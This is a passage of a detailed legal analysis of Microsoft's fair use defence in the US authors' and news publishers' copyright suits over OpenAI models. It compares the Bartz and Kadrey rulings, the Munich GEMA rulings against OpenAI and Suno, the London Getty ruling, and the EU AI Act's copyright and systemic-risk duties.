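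Accolade and Connectix did not want Sega's or Sony's creative expression, and their own products did not benefit from it. Judge Chhabria thought this made their cases a poor guide to LLMs.

The precedents establish that copying a whole work can be fair, but they offer less support for the claim that an important invention justifies the copying behind it. The Authors Guild cites a 2014 ruling on HathiTrust, a searchable library of scanned books, in which the Second Circuit said that a use does not become transformative by making an invaluable contribution to science.

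Microsoft treats the second and third factors briefly. It admits that training uses full copies of works at the core of copyright, but cites *Authors Guild v. Google* for the rule that full copying can be fair if it suits a transformative purpose and doesn't offer a competing substitute. The condition about substitutes makes the third factor depend partly on the market too.

### What Microsoft takes from *Bartz* and *Kadrey*

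The two California rulings came two days apart in June 2025. Both favoured the company on training, but the judges disagreed about much of the reasoning.

| Question | Alsup, *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Chhabria, *Kadrey v. Meta* |
|---|---|---|
| Is training transformative? | Yes, "spectacularly so" | Yes, highly |
| Can training justify downloading pirated books? | Probably never, and it did not justify keeping them in a permanent library | Yes, a court must consider the download in light of its purpose |
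| Do lost fees for training licences count as harm? | No | No |
| Does competition from AI-written books count as harm? | No | Yes, and it will often decide the case |
| Why did the company win on training? | Nearly every factor favoured it | The authors had no meaningful evidence of harm to their market |

Microsoft cites both judges on transformation and lost licence fees, but follows Chhabria on pirated copies and Alsup on competing books. The authors rely on the other judge for each of the last two points. Microsoft correctly reports that Chhabria found no evidence of the harm he described. It doesn't mention his prediction that authors will often win once they have such evidence, or his view that unlicensed training will be illegal in most cases.

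The authors argue that the facts in both rulings differ from those in their case. Neither judge had evidence that the company meant its model to compete with the plaintiffs, they say, whereas OpenAI's head of writing quality, Tarun Gogineni, said he wanted that competition. The Authors Guild quotes his 2025 posts about having GPT models write the last two books of George R.R. Martin's series *A Song of Ice and Fire*.

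The posts are embarrassing for OpenAI, but they are weaker evidence of its purpose than they look. Gogineni wrote them after OpenAI had released all seven models in the case, and one post was about GPT-5, which Judge Stein excluded. Gogineni joined OpenAI in 2022, so his posts can't show why the company trained GPT-3 two years earlier. The authors' other evidence of purpose may be stronger, but most of it is blacked out.

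The authors also overstate what Chhabria said about such a purpose. They say he acknowledged that the first factor would favour the plaintiffs if a company designed its model to write competing books. In the footnote they cite, he wrote only that training such a model could be "less transformative" but would probably still be somewhat transformative.

Neither ruling binds Judge Stein, and no appeals court has reviewed either one. According to Contreras (2026), *Bartz* settled, and nobody filed an early appeal of the fair use ruling in *Kadrey*, which was heading for trial on other issues.

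Microsoft's brief omits *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, in which a Delaware court ruled in February 2025 that Ross, a legal search company, had not made fair use of Westlaw's case summaries. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* reports that the trial judge called the issues "hard" and sent them for an early appeal. The omission is understandable, since Ross had trained a search tool that competed directly with Westlaw and did not write new text, but the case was also the authors' best example of a court rejecting fair use for AI training. On 29 September the appeals court also ruled against Ross but distinguished its tool from generative AI, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

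### Where the 24 Copilot responses fit

Microsoft gives three answers to the objection that LLMs memorize books, and the Copilot count is part of the third.

First, Microsoft says that the purpose of training is not to repeat text. Engineers try to prevent memorization, because a model that only repeated its training data would have little value. Microsoft cites *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a Second Circuit case about photocopied journal articles, to argue that the dominant purpose of the copying is what matters.

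Second, Microsoft argues that memorization would not change the result. Google kept exact copies of books in its database, and search engines keep copies of much of the web. Judge Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models contained compressed copies of the authors' books and still found the training fair use.

Microsoft's third and fallback answer is that memorization is more a technical curiosity than a practical problem. It supports this with Shan's extraction test and his search of the Copilot logs. If Judge Stein accepts either of the first two answers, he doesn't need Shan's results to decide whether training is transformative.

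If Shan had found 24,000 matching responses, or one for every 342 conversations, the first answer would be less persuasive. Microsoft could still say that its partner's engineers had trained the model to write new text and had not wanted it to produce such matches.

The second answer would be weakened more than Microsoft admits. Judge Alsup stressed repeatedly that no infringing text had reached Claude's users, relied on that fact under the first, third and fourth factors, and said that infringing output would have made it a different case. Judge Chhabria relied on evidence that neither side's expert could make Llama produce more than 50 tokens in a row from the plaintiffs' books, even with prompts designed for the purpose.

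Microsoft can't say the same of OpenAI's models, because Shan extracted a 1,899-word passage of *A Game of Thrones* from them. The extraction evidence is already worse for the defendants than it was for Meta. The low count from ordinary conversations helps Microsoft argue that its case still resembles the two California cases, so the count matters more than its place in the brief suggests.

The length of the matches might matter more than their number. Google Books snippets could reveal as much as 16% of a book in scattered pieces, and the Second Circuit still found no significant harm. It said a coherent block of that size would raise "a very different question". A 30-word match is 0.03% of a 100,000-word novel. A few answers that each gave a user a whole chapter could hurt Microsoft's case more than thousands of isolated sentences.

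Copied output is most relevant to the fourth factor, market harm, because a reader who gets enough of a novel from Copilot might not buy it. But Microsoft leaves the count out of its argument on that factor and relies on sales evidence and the difference between books and AI models. A much higher count would not affect its argument about licence fees. The complaint about competing books would remain even if the count were zero, because a new romance novel can take readers from an old one without repeating any of its sentences.

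### Commercial purpose and the *Warhol* test

Microsoft concedes that OpenAI trained its models for commercial reasons and that it partnered with OpenAI for commercial reasons too. It argues that this should count for little because most people who copy a work for a new purpose hope to make money, as did all the companies in its main precedents. It adds that the money comes from relationships among trillions of tokens, whereas an advertiser who borrows a famous line profits from that particular line.

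The Second Circuit has generally supported this view. In the passage Microsoft quotes from *Authors Guild v. Google*, the court refused to let commercial motive outweigh a convincing transformative purpose combined with the "absence of significant substitutive competition". Microsoft needs both, so it can't fully settle the commercial question in its favor until it has shown that AI-written text does not significantly compete with the books as a substitute.

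The Supreme Court made commercial purpose more important in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). Warhol had based a series of portraits of the musician Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. After Prince died, Warhol's foundation licensed one of them to a magazine for an issue about him. The court held that the first factor favoured Goldsmith despite the portrait's new style and message, because she also licensed photographs of Prince to magazines and the foundation's use was commercial.

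Under *Warhol*, a court asks how much the purpose of the new use differs from the original's and weighs that difference against the commercial nature of the use. It also asks what justifies copying that particular work, especially when the result could replace the original.

The first question favors training, because nobody chooses between reading *Cleopatra* and training a model on it the way a magazine editor could choose between Goldsmith's photograph and Warhol's portrait. The purposes are closer if the court considers how people use the finished model, since some use it to write books.

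Microsoft has a harder time justifying the copying. The Authors Guild argues that OpenAI could have built a working general-purpose model without *Cleopatra* or *A Game of Thrones*, and says that both companies admit it. Under *Warhol*, it is not enough for a copier to show that the work was helpful. The authors also cite Judge Stein's own 2001 ruling on the BBC's use of a song in a programme about Irish politics. He wrote that the first factor could not favour the BBC if there were "equally informative non-infringing alternatives".

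Judge Alsup had a good answer to part of this. He wrote that copying must be reasonably necessary but need not be strictly necessary. A company that needs hundreds of thousands of books can't show that it needs any one of them, and using one is about as reasonable as using the next. If strict necessity were required, every author could defeat the defence by pointing to other authors' books.

That answer works better against a single author than against authors as a group. It doesn't explain why OpenAI needed unlicensed books when it might have used public-domain works or paid for licences. Alsup accepted that Anthropic could have trained its model without the plaintiffs' books, or any books, at greater expense. He excused the copying partly because good examples of writing improved the model and none of the authors' text reached the public.

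Microsoft also argues that a book's value for training is a reason to find fair use. It cites *Warhol*, but the passage it cites is about copying that is reasonably necessary to a new purpose, and a book can be useful for training without being necessary for it.

Microsoft also goes further than Judge Chhabria by calling the commercial purpose "largely irrelevant" to the first factor. He agreed that commercial purpose usually matters less when a use is highly transformative, but he said courts shouldn't ignore it when Meta expected between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion in revenue from generative AI over ten years. He thought it could matter a great deal if the copying also harmed the market. For example, a nonprofit that trained a model for medical research might be allowed to cause some harm that a company selling the model would not.

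### Lost sales, licence fees and competing books

The fourth factor covers only certain financial losses. If a savage review ruins a novel's sales, the novelist has no copyright complaint about the review's quotations, because nobody reads the review as a replacement for the novel. Courts consider whether the copy substitutes for the original, and what would happen if many people did what the defendant did.

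Microsoft's simplest argument is that an LLM doesn't replace a book. It says that a reader who wants *The Street Lawyer* will not accept an LLM instead, and that OpenAI does not sell reading material. Microsoft also cites the authors' testimony and an analysis of their sales.

This argument is flawed because it compares the book with the model, when readers would compare the book with what the model writes. Someone who wants the story of *A Game of Thrones* without its length might be satisfied by a detailed summary from ChatGPT. But the authors' case is also flawed, because the available logs contain few long copied passages. Anyone may also use the facts in a history book, so a reader who gets those facts from a chatbot has not necessarily received anything the author owns.

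The authors say they don't need sales figures to prove harm. In *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), the Second Circuit found it self-evident that free digital copies of books would reduce sales. Judge Chhabria thought this reasoning did not carry over to training. The Internet Archive gave readers the books themselves, but to find harm from Llama without evidence, a court would have to assume that people will use it to write books, that readers will buy those instead of the plaintiffs' books, and that training on copyrighted works made the difference. He was right that this is too much to assume, though each step is plausible.

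A second kind of loss is the fee OpenAI might have paid for a training licence. Microsoft objects that counting this fee is circular, because every unlicensed copier has failed to pay for a licence, so the fourth factor would favour the copyright owner in every case. Microsoft says existing licence deals don't solve the problem, because AI companies may be paying to avoid lawsuits, and because the Second Circuit has said owners can't claim a transformative market simply by selling licences in it.

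The authors' best precedent is *Texaco*, where the Second Circuit counted lost licence fees because publishers already had a practical system for licensing photocopies. But Texaco's researchers had made ordinary copies of articles for their files, which the court did not consider transformative. Whether lost fees count therefore depends largely on who wins the first factor.

*Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018) is a more awkward precedent for Microsoft, which doesn't cite it in this brief. TVEyes recorded television broadcasts and let its clients search for and watch clips. The Second Circuit found this somewhat transformative but still counted Fox's lost licensing revenue against TVEyes. Microsoft could reply that TVEyes showed Fox's programmes to its customers, while training doesn't show books to anyone. That difference is real, but under this precedent a transformative purpose doesn't automatically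 rule out a claim for lost fees.

Microsoft also argues that licensing is impractical, because training requires text from millions of authors who are hard to find and expensive to negotiate with, and there is no accepted way to price each author's contribution. Meta's experience partly supports this. According to Judge Chhabria, Meta discussed spending up to $100 million on licences before finding that publishers generally did not hold the necessary rights. But he called it "ridiculous" to suggest that rulings against AI companies would stop the technology. If the books are valuable enough, companies will find a way to pay for them, and publishers will have a reason to collect the rights from their authors.

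The third theory, market dilution, is the greatest threat to Microsoft. Under this theory, an LLM harms authors by helping people produce huge numbers of competing books, even if none of them copies anything. Judge Chhabria gave the example of a reader who buys a romance novel written by an LLM instead of one written by a person. He thought AI-written books would hardly affect Agatha Christie's sales but could prevent the next Agatha Christie from finding readers.

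Microsoft replies that copyright is supposed to encourage new books. It argues that an author owns her own words but has no right to be protected from other people's novels in the same genre. Judge Alsup took the same view, and compared the authors' complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write well. Microsoft adds that the predicted flood of competing books is speculative, and that most consumers say they would not buy a book written by AI.

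Chhabria had already rejected the school comparison. A teacher who photocopies a novel may help one student become a writer, but a company that trains an LLM lets millions of people produce books with very little time or effort. Earlier courts could ignore a small indirect loss from one competing work, but in his view courts can't assume the loss will stay small when one product can generate millions of works.

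The authors still have to show that the copying caused the loss. Chhabria said the right comparison is with a world where LLMs are trained without copyrighted books. Suppose a novelist would sell 10,000 copies in a world without LLMs, 9,000 if companies trained them only on public-domain and licensed text, and 8,500 if they also used unlicensed books. The unlicensed training would then account for 500 of the 1,500 lost sales. The real figures would be very hard to estimate.

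This creates a difficulty for both sides. The authors say OpenAI didn't need their books, to defeat Microsoft's justification, but to prove dilution they have to show that books like theirs made OpenAI's models better at competing with them. They can reconcile these claims by arguing that a model can write code or recommend a park without having trained on novels, but has to train on good fiction to write it well. Microsoft's problem is that the more it stresses that models need a wide range of good text, the easier it becomes to believe that books improved the models' writing.

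The named plaintiffs are also poor examples of writers at risk. Readers buy a John Grisham novel because Grisham wrote it, and Chhabria expected well-known authors to lose little to AI-written books. Lesser-known writers in the proposed class might have a much stronger claim.

Dilution is nevertheless the authors' best chance of avoiding defeat on training. Chhabria wrote that the fourth factor would have gone to trial if the authors suing Meta had offered any evidence that a jury could have used to find in their favour, even though Meta's use was highly transformative. Those authors had barely mentioned dilution, but the ones suing OpenAI and Microsoft make it central and offer studies of the book market. If Judge Stein follows Chhabria on the law, Microsoft will have to show that no reasonable jury could believe this evidence, which won't matter if he follows Alsup instead.

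A court may also consider the benefits to the public. Microsoft lists tutoring, medical diagnosis, scientific research and help for pro bono lawyers. But under *Google v. Oracle*, the most relevant benefits are those tied to creating new expression. Chhabria gave little weight to an LLM's ability to help with someone's taxes, and he would probably treat most of Microsoft's list the same way. Microsoft's stronger point is that people use LLMs to write, although this use also creates the competition the authors fear.

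### How Microsoft defends Copilot itself

In the News cases, Microsoft has to defend Copilot as well as training. PPC Land reports that Microsoft filed a separate motion against all the claims by the New York Times and the Daily News publishers, with declarations from technical and economic experts and several company witnesses. According to MLex, Microsoft repeats its argument that training is a new use far beyond any existing market. For Copilot, it relies on the opt-out from retrieval and on what it calls a lack of evidence that readers substitute Copilot's answers for the publishers' work.

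According to MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026), the publishers respond by quoting Microsoft's lead counsel, who said that AI chatbots are "actually designed to answer your question" instead of giving users a list of links. They also cite Microsoft's records, which show that people clicked through to the publishers' websites less often from Copilot than from ordinary Bing search, though the figures are blacked out.

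Fewer clicks could hurt a newspaper, but they don't prove that Copilot replaced anything protected by copyright. A user may have wanted only last night's score, a fact that anyone can repeat. The publishers' case is stronger when Copilot's answer uses a reporter's sentences or follows an article closely enough to replace it. The right to opt out doesn't fully answer that complaint, since copyright law normally requires permission before copying.

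PPC Land says the publishers are seeking judgment on retrieval and output only against Microsoft, because they consider the same issues premature against OpenAI until the court decides a request for sanctions. The answers at issue in the publishers' motion are therefore Copilot's.

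## The press report of a tension, and the European rules it cited

The Next Web's article focused on Microsoft selling GPT-6 Astra in the same week that it told a court Copilot rarely repeats books. By the article's account, Microsoft argues in one document that "the model barely retains anything" and uses the other to advertise what the model can do. The Next Web added that European law tests neither claim, because its rules concern what a model contains and can do.

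The article gives inconsistent dates for the launch, placing it two days before the motion of 4 September but also on 3 September, the date on Microsoft's post. It calls both documents filings, although one is a blog post. More seriously, it refers to "the model" as if both documents were about the same one. The Copilot conversations took place before Astra went on sale, so older models must have written the answers.

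Other outlets covered the motions differently. Axios treated them as a fight over money, in which a win for the Times could "wreak havoc" on AI companies' business models and a loss could take away publishers' control of their work. MLex's *Microsoft moves for judgment against authors’ US copyright claims* (2026) highlighted Microsoft's description of training as "exceedingly transformative". The Verge and Abu-Fadel both led with the chat logs. Abu-Fadel, who edited her article from an AI-written draft, included a reply from Ian Crosby, the Times's lead counsel, who said the companies had used the paper's journalism to build products that can replace it. Neither Axios nor Abu-Fadel mentions Astra.

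### Can a very capable model repeat very little?

Microsoft would predict this combination, since it says the aim of training is to generalize, not to repeat text. Solving new problems doesn't obviously require repeating old text. If Astra finds a bug in a company's private software, for example, it can't have copied the answer from its training data.

But a model can be very capable and still memorize books. Larger models are usually more capable, and they also tend to memorize more, as the tests of Llama showed. Memorizing some books also needn't use much of a model's capacity. A 100,000-word novel has about 600,000 characters, which a good compression program might reduce to 1.5 million bits. At that rate, all 212 books in the authors' case would need about 320 million bits. If each of GPT-4's reported 1.76 trillion parameters could hold just one bit, the books would take up about 0.02%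 of them. Models don't store text as efficiently as a compression program does, so the books could take up much more space, but the model would still have plenty left.

OpenAI's models could therefore be highly capable and have a low count of copied text whether or not they have memorized many books. The combination wouldn't prove a claim by The Next Web that Microsoft contradicted itself, or a claim by Microsoft that the models contain none of the books.

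### What Microsoft said about retention

The Next Web's summary also doesn't clearly separate what Copilot wrote from what the model retained. The count of 24 covers only what Copilot wrote. Microsoft denies that a finished model contains copies of books, but it mainly argues that memorization wouldn't matter to fair use.

Microsoft contributed to the confusion by calling "memorization" something of a misnomer, on the grounds that people infer it from a model's output instead of observing it in the model. If the word means only that text from books appears in answers, finding few such answers in the logs does show little memorization.

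That account of the research is wrong, or at least out of date, because Cooper and colleagues measured memorization from Llama's published parameters without having the model generate text. OpenAI keeps the parameters of GPT-4 and GPT-4o secret, so outsiders mostly have to judge those models by their output, which limits the evidence but doesn't change what memorization is.

### A better case for a tension

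Microsoft's court brief is partly a sales pitch. The fair use defence depends on how useful LLMs are, so the launch of Astra supports the brief on this point.

Microsoft's position on market harm is much harder to reconcile with the model's capability. The company calls a flood of competing AI-written books "purely speculative", but an agent like Astra can work through a long task and return a finished document, which should make it easier to produce whole books. The best argument for a tension is therefore about competition, and the Copilot count is almost irrelevant to it.

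Microsoft can fairly reply that it advertises Astra for programming and office work, not for writing novels. Its expert Catherine Tucker says that having more books doesn't automatically reduce demand for existing ones. David Henry Hwang, one of the authors, testified that he didn't believe the companies' models were hurting the market for his plays.

This should be enough for the present case, because the authors need evidence of harm from the seven models they are suing over, which are older and don't include Astra. It is weaker support for the ruling Microsoft wants, which would cover training any general-purpose LLM. Hwang testified before Astra went on sale, and readers' lack of interest in books by earlier models is a poor guide to their interest in books by better ones. If the evidence is about weaker models, Judge Stein has a good reason to rule narrowly.

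The money from Astra adds little to the plaintiffs' case. Microsoft already concedes a commercial purpose, which US courts give less weight when a use is highly transformative. The plaintiffs also allege commercial conduct that is actually in the case. In a heading of their brief, the Authors Guild and its co-plaintiffs call OpenAI's downloads from pirate sites "Blatantly Commercial", and in announcing their motion, the Authors Guild accused the two companies of trading books "as currency".

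Another Microsoft business is harder to reconcile with the company's legal brief than Astra is. Microsoft has launched a marketplace where publishers can license their content for use in AI, according to Abu-Fadel. The marketplace doesn't solve the problem Microsoft stresses in court, which is finding millions of individual authors. Still, Microsoft's doubt that a market for training data will develop is awkward when the company is building a market for content used in AI.

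### Song lyrics in GPT-4 and GPT-4o

The European half of The Next Web's argument relies on a Munich court's ruling about the music generator Suno. The same court had already ruled against OpenAI in a case more like the authors' case, because both involve text and two of the same models.

On 11 November 2025 the court upheld most of the claims of GEMA, a German society that manages rights for composers, lyricists and music publishers. GEMA had argued that OpenAI's models memorized lyrics by nine well-known German authors and that the chatbot repeated large parts of them when asked simple questions, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI* identifies the models as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, both of which are on Judge Stein's list.

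PwC's *LG München* explains that the judges compared the lyrics in the training data with the chatbot's answers, and ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. They didn't need to look inside the models. OpenAI could not defend itself by pointing out that a model contains only probabilities spread across many parameters, because, CMS reports, it was enough for the model to produce recognizable lyrics.

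The court found copying in both the model and its answers, according to Meese (2025) in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*. It also held OpenAI responsible for the answers. Thyagarajan reports in *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* that typing a simple question does not shift liability to the user. GEMA lost only its claim that OpenAI had violated the authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

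The court ordered OpenAI not to reproduce the lyrics or store them on infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI's appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

Lyrics are an easier case than novels because many websites copy them, which makes memorization more likely, and because they are short. Thirty words could be a tenth of a lyric but only a tiny part of a novel. The ruling still creates a problem for Microsoft's claim that a finished model contains parameters and not copies, because a court examined the same models and found that they contain both.

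### Six songs and 338 prompts

Suno is a US company whose system generates recordings from written requests. GEMA sued it over the music of six songs, not their words. GEMA's staff and lawyers gave the system the original lyrics, a title and a general style such as "Latino Pop", but did not specify a melody, rhythm or harmony. The Munich Regional Court I (2026) counted 338 such prompts, and GEMA submitted one recording for each song.

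| Song | Identical prompts | One recording as a share of the prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | 176 | 0.6% |
| "Big in Japan" | 124 | 0.8% |
| "Daddy Cool" | 14 | 7.1% |
| "Forever Young" | 12 | 8.3% |
| "Rasputin" | 8 | 12.5% |
| "Mambo No. 5" (chorus) | 4 | 25.0% |

These shares are minimums. GEMA said that other attempts had also infringed and that it had chosen the clearest example for each song, but it didn't submit the others to the court.

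The judges listened to the recordings, compared the scores and found all six songs recognizable. They reasoned that the melodies must have come from the model, because lyrics restrict the music only slightly and a composer can set the same words as a slow ballad or a fast dance song. The same reasoning applies to the long passage of *A Game of Thrones* that Shan extracted in the authors' case.

On 31 July 2026 the court ruled that Suno's models contained copies of the songs. EU law covers copying "in any manner and in any form", and German courts ask whether someone has fixed a work physically so that people can perceive it, with a machine if necessary. The models' parameters were on servers in Germany, and an ordinary user could get the music out with a simple prompt. The court compared this way of storing the songs to an MP3, which discards some of the sound, and to a type of JPEG that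 spreads an image's information throughout the file.

Suno objected that a copy must have a stable, identifiable form that doesn't depend on the prompt. The judges replied that the parameters already met that condition, and that a copy can exist even if only someone with full access to them could perceive the work. This passage best supports The Next Web. If a song is in the model, this claim doesn't depend on how often, if ever, users hear it.

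Suno also argued that its model was too small to hold its training data, which included millions of recordings. The court called this irrelevant because GEMA had never claimed that the model stored all of them. The court was right, since a model too small to store all its training data can still store some of it, just as 212 books could fit into a small part of GPT-4.

The court also goes too far in concluding that a single matching output can prove memorization. It noted that the core of the model always calculates the same probabilities from the same prompt, and that chance enters only when the software uses them to choose the output. The conclusion is convincing for a whole song that appears once in 176 attempts, since the odds of producing it by accident are negligible. But for weaker traces of a book, courts will need a minimum probability or a comparison with works the model was not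 trained on, like those researchers use to rule out guessing.

### Why the exception for data mining did not help

As The Next Web says, EU law has no general equivalent of fair use, but it has an exception for text and data mining. A company may copy works to analyse them for patterns if it has lawful access and the owners haven't reserved their rights.

The Munich judges accepted that this exception can cover AI training. They applied it to copies a company makes while assembling its dataset, because those only prepare for the analysis. They held that it doesn't protect a copy that remains in the finished model, because that copy serves no further analysis. Suno also lacked lawful access, since it had bypassed a YouTube mechanism for preventing downloads.

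The court added that if developers can't prevent memorization with current technology, the exception does not cover training on protected works. Read literally, this would exclude almost every large model, because no developer can guarantee that its model has memorized nothing. But the judges also wrote that "Not all models memorize their training data" (quoted in PPC Land, *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*, 2026). A higher court may have to decide whether one memorized song makes the whole training run unlawful, or only the copy of that song.

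### Where the number of copies mattered in Munich

GEMA lost one claim because the songs were hard to generate. German law gives authors a separate right to make a work available to the public at a time each person chooses. The court said that a user who may have to enter the same prompt 176 times isn't choosing when to hear the song. The low output rate therefore defeated part of GEMA's case, which The Next Web cites to show that such rates are irrelevant.

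GEMA won instead under a broader right of communication to the public. The court relied on the size of Suno's audience, about 2.2 million visitors in one month of 2024. With so many people using the service, the court thought the public had access to the songs even if only one prompt in four, or one in 176, produced a recognizable one. PPC Land reports that the court used the same figures to find harm to the market.

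That second use of the figures is doubtful. GEMA measured its rates on people who had entered the lyrics of a particular song, and most visitors presumably asked for something else. The estimate, like Microsoft's rate for Copilot, depends on how many people asked for the work. The Munich court had some evidence that people do this, including YouTube tutorials on making cover versions with Suno, but it had no count of them.

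The court also had to consider fair use. Suno had trained its models in the United States, and under EU rules on which country's law applies, the judges had to assess that training under US copyright law. Suno made almost the same argument as Microsoft, that infringing outputs were extremely rare, if they happened at all, and so did not change the purpose of training. The court answered that infringing outputs had happened, were serious and were the core of the dispute.

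All four fair use factors counted against Suno, according to SKW Schwarz's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026). The judges agreed that training a music model can be transformative in general, but they looked at the disputed recordings, which closely resembled the originals. They considered *Bartz* and *Kadrey* different because users in those cases had received little or none of the plaintiffs' text. The law firm concludes that, for this court, fair use depends on how similar the outputs are to the originals, not on whether the training method is transformative in general.

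This part of the ruling doesn't bind Judge Stein, and its treatment of the first factor is weak because the court judged the purpose of training on millions of recordings by six outputs that GEMA's own people had obtained. Under *Texaco*, which Microsoft cites, the dominant purpose of the copying matters more. The outputs were also far more complete than a 30-word match. The ruling is still a warning for Microsoft, because the court accepted Microsoft's basic view of training but rejected the defence once it saw substantial copies.

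### London found no copies in the model

A week before the OpenAI ruling in Munich, the High Court in London reached a different result. Getty Images, a photo agency, had sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. On 4 November 2025 the court found that the model's parameters do not store copies of the training images, according to PPC Land.

Getty had dropped its claim over the training because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. It argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The judge accepted that an infringing copy could be intangible, but held that a model that has never contained a copy of a picture isn't an infringing copy of it.

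The two courts could both be right on their facts. One compared specific songs with specific recordings and found them recognizable, while the other found that a different system did not store its training images. Under the English ruling, a copyright owner can't win on storage alone without showing that the model contains a copy. If the training also took place abroad, the owner may have little left to complain about except output. How often the work appears in that output is then likely to matter for damages, if not for liability.

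Appeal courts had not resolved the question in either country by August 2026. The EU Court of Justice may settle part of it in case C-250/25, in which a Hungarian publisher sued Google over a chatbot's use of its article. The Hungarian court asked whether training a chatbot involves copying, whether the data mining exception applies and who is responsible for its answers. The case was pending in 2025, when Meese wrote about the OpenAI ruling.

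Suno had asked the Munich judges to send their own questions to the EU Court, but they refused because they considered its existing rulings clear enough. That seems overconfident, since those rulings are about things like memory cards, satellite decoders and music samples. Germany's highest civil court would have less freedom to refuse if the case reached it.

### What the AI Act requires

The Next Web also cites Article 55 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It correctly says that the duties in Article 55 don't depend on how often a model repeats a book. But the Act covers copyright in Article 53, which The Next Web doesn't mention.

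Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build products with the model. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including copyright holders' right to opt out of data mining, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Act gave providers of models already on the market, including the seven in the authors' case, until August 2027 to comply.

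These rules don't replace copyright law, and a company could publish a perfect summary and still infringe. Suno argued that the EU must have meant to let companies sell models without licences for everything in them, since otherwise requiring a policy and a summary would make little sense. The Munich Regional Court I rejected this because the summary is supposed to help copyright owners find out about uses of their work and enforce their rights.

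Article 55 adds duties for the most capable models, which the Act says may carry "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is capable enough if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. OpenAI reportedly trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips. If each chip averaged 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, together they would pass that threshold in about three days, so Astra almost certainly qualifies.

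The provider of such a model must test it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The main risks in the EU's code of practice are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity is highly relevant to these duties, unlike a count of copied novels.

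Astra's capabilities matter under European law, even if Microsoft's advertising doesn't. The report also overstates the difference between capability and output, because testers learn what a model can do largely by studying what it produces.

### Who is the provider?

The Act defines a provider as a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name or trademark. OpenAI developed Astra, and Microsoft sells it in Foundry as an OpenAI model. OpenAI is therefore most naturally the provider, and it has the duties in Articles 53 and 55.

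Microsoft's role under the Act depends on the product. Copilot is Microsoft's own AI system, even when it uses an OpenAI model, so Microsoft has a system provider's duties for it. Microsoft is also the provider of the MAI models, which it develops itself. It could become the provider of a modified OpenAI model, but the European Commission's guidelines suggest this would take a very large change, generally one that uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training.

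Copyright liability doesn't follow the same division. In the Munich case, Suno had trained the model, offered it to users and arranged for its storage in Germany, so the court didn't need to separate these roles. OpenAI trained Astra, while Microsoft hosts it and sells access. The court's reasoning on outputs would place liability mainly on OpenAI, because it emphasized who chose the training data and designed the model. Its reasoning on storage could be more of a problem for Microsoft if the company keeps a model containing memorized works on German servers.

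Server location could therefore matter a great deal. The Next Web notes that Microsoft launched Astra with global and US options but none that keeps processing within the EU. It treats this as a gap for European customers worried about depending on foreign cloud services. But an EU option might add to Microsoft's legal risk, because under the Munich rulings, bringing the parameters to Germany could create a copy there.

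### The promise to prevent infringing output

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they meet their duties. OpenAI and Microsoft both signed it, including a copyright chapter in which they promise to use "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards against output that reproduces protected training content in an infringing way, and to forbid infringing uses in their terms.

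The code doesn't set a maximum rate, but a provider can hardly judge its safeguards without measuring how often they fail. A count like Microsoft's is therefore relevant in Europe, though it can't excuse an infringement. The code states that following it does not amount to compliance with copyright law, a sentence quoted against Suno by the Munich Regional Court I.

The promise applies to a provider's model whether the provider uses it in its own product or supplies it to another company. OpenAI is therefore responsible for keeping the promise for GPT-4o, even when the answer appears in Copilot. To judge OpenAI's safeguards, a regulator would need both the Copilot count and results from customers who use the model with other filters or none.

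## September to December 2026: the answers from authors, publishers and others

In their own motion of 4 September, the authors asked Judge Stein for five rulings. The first is that they own their copyrights and the companies copied their books, which they say nobody disputes. The next three are that it was not fair use to download the books from pirate sources, train on them, or distribute copies of them. The last is that Microsoft is vicariously liable for OpenAI's infringement.

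The Authors Guild and its co-plaintiffs argue first about the downloads and then about training. If Judge Stein agrees with them that each act of copying needs its own defence, he could accept Microsoft's whole account of training and still rule against OpenAI over the pirated books. The plaintiffs say they left their contributory claim against Microsoft out of the motion because it depends on disputed facts.

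The motion covers 194 books, 18 fewer than the 212 that Shan searched for.

### What the authors say about repeated text

One section of the authors' brief is headed "The In-Suit LLMs Reproduce Plaintiffs' Copyrighted Material to End Users." Redactions hide nearly everything under that heading, so the public can't see whether the authors dispute the count of 24 Copilot responses or how they explain it. Their October brief opposing Microsoft's motion is also heavily redacted, according to PayAuthors' *Authors ask the court to deny Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). Entangled Text reports that by late November the authors were relying on the passages Shan had extracted in his tests, not on anything from the Copilot logs.

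A legible line elsewhere in the September brief quotes an OpenAI presentation, which said that "the training objective" made OpenAI's "models want to regurgitate" the text they were trained on. The quotation helps the authors answer Microsoft's claim that repetition isn't the purpose of training, but it describes a tendency of the method, not what OpenAI hoped to get from it. An engineer could write the same sentence in a talk about preventing regurgitation.

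### Two rounds of downloads from LibGen

The authors say OpenAI first downloaded books from LibGen in October and November 2018. Microsoft invested its first $1 billion the following year, and OpenAI employees then downloaded more books using torrents, a file-sharing method in which users fetch pieces of a file from one another. The US Trade Representative had listed LibGen as a "notorious market" for piracy since 2017.

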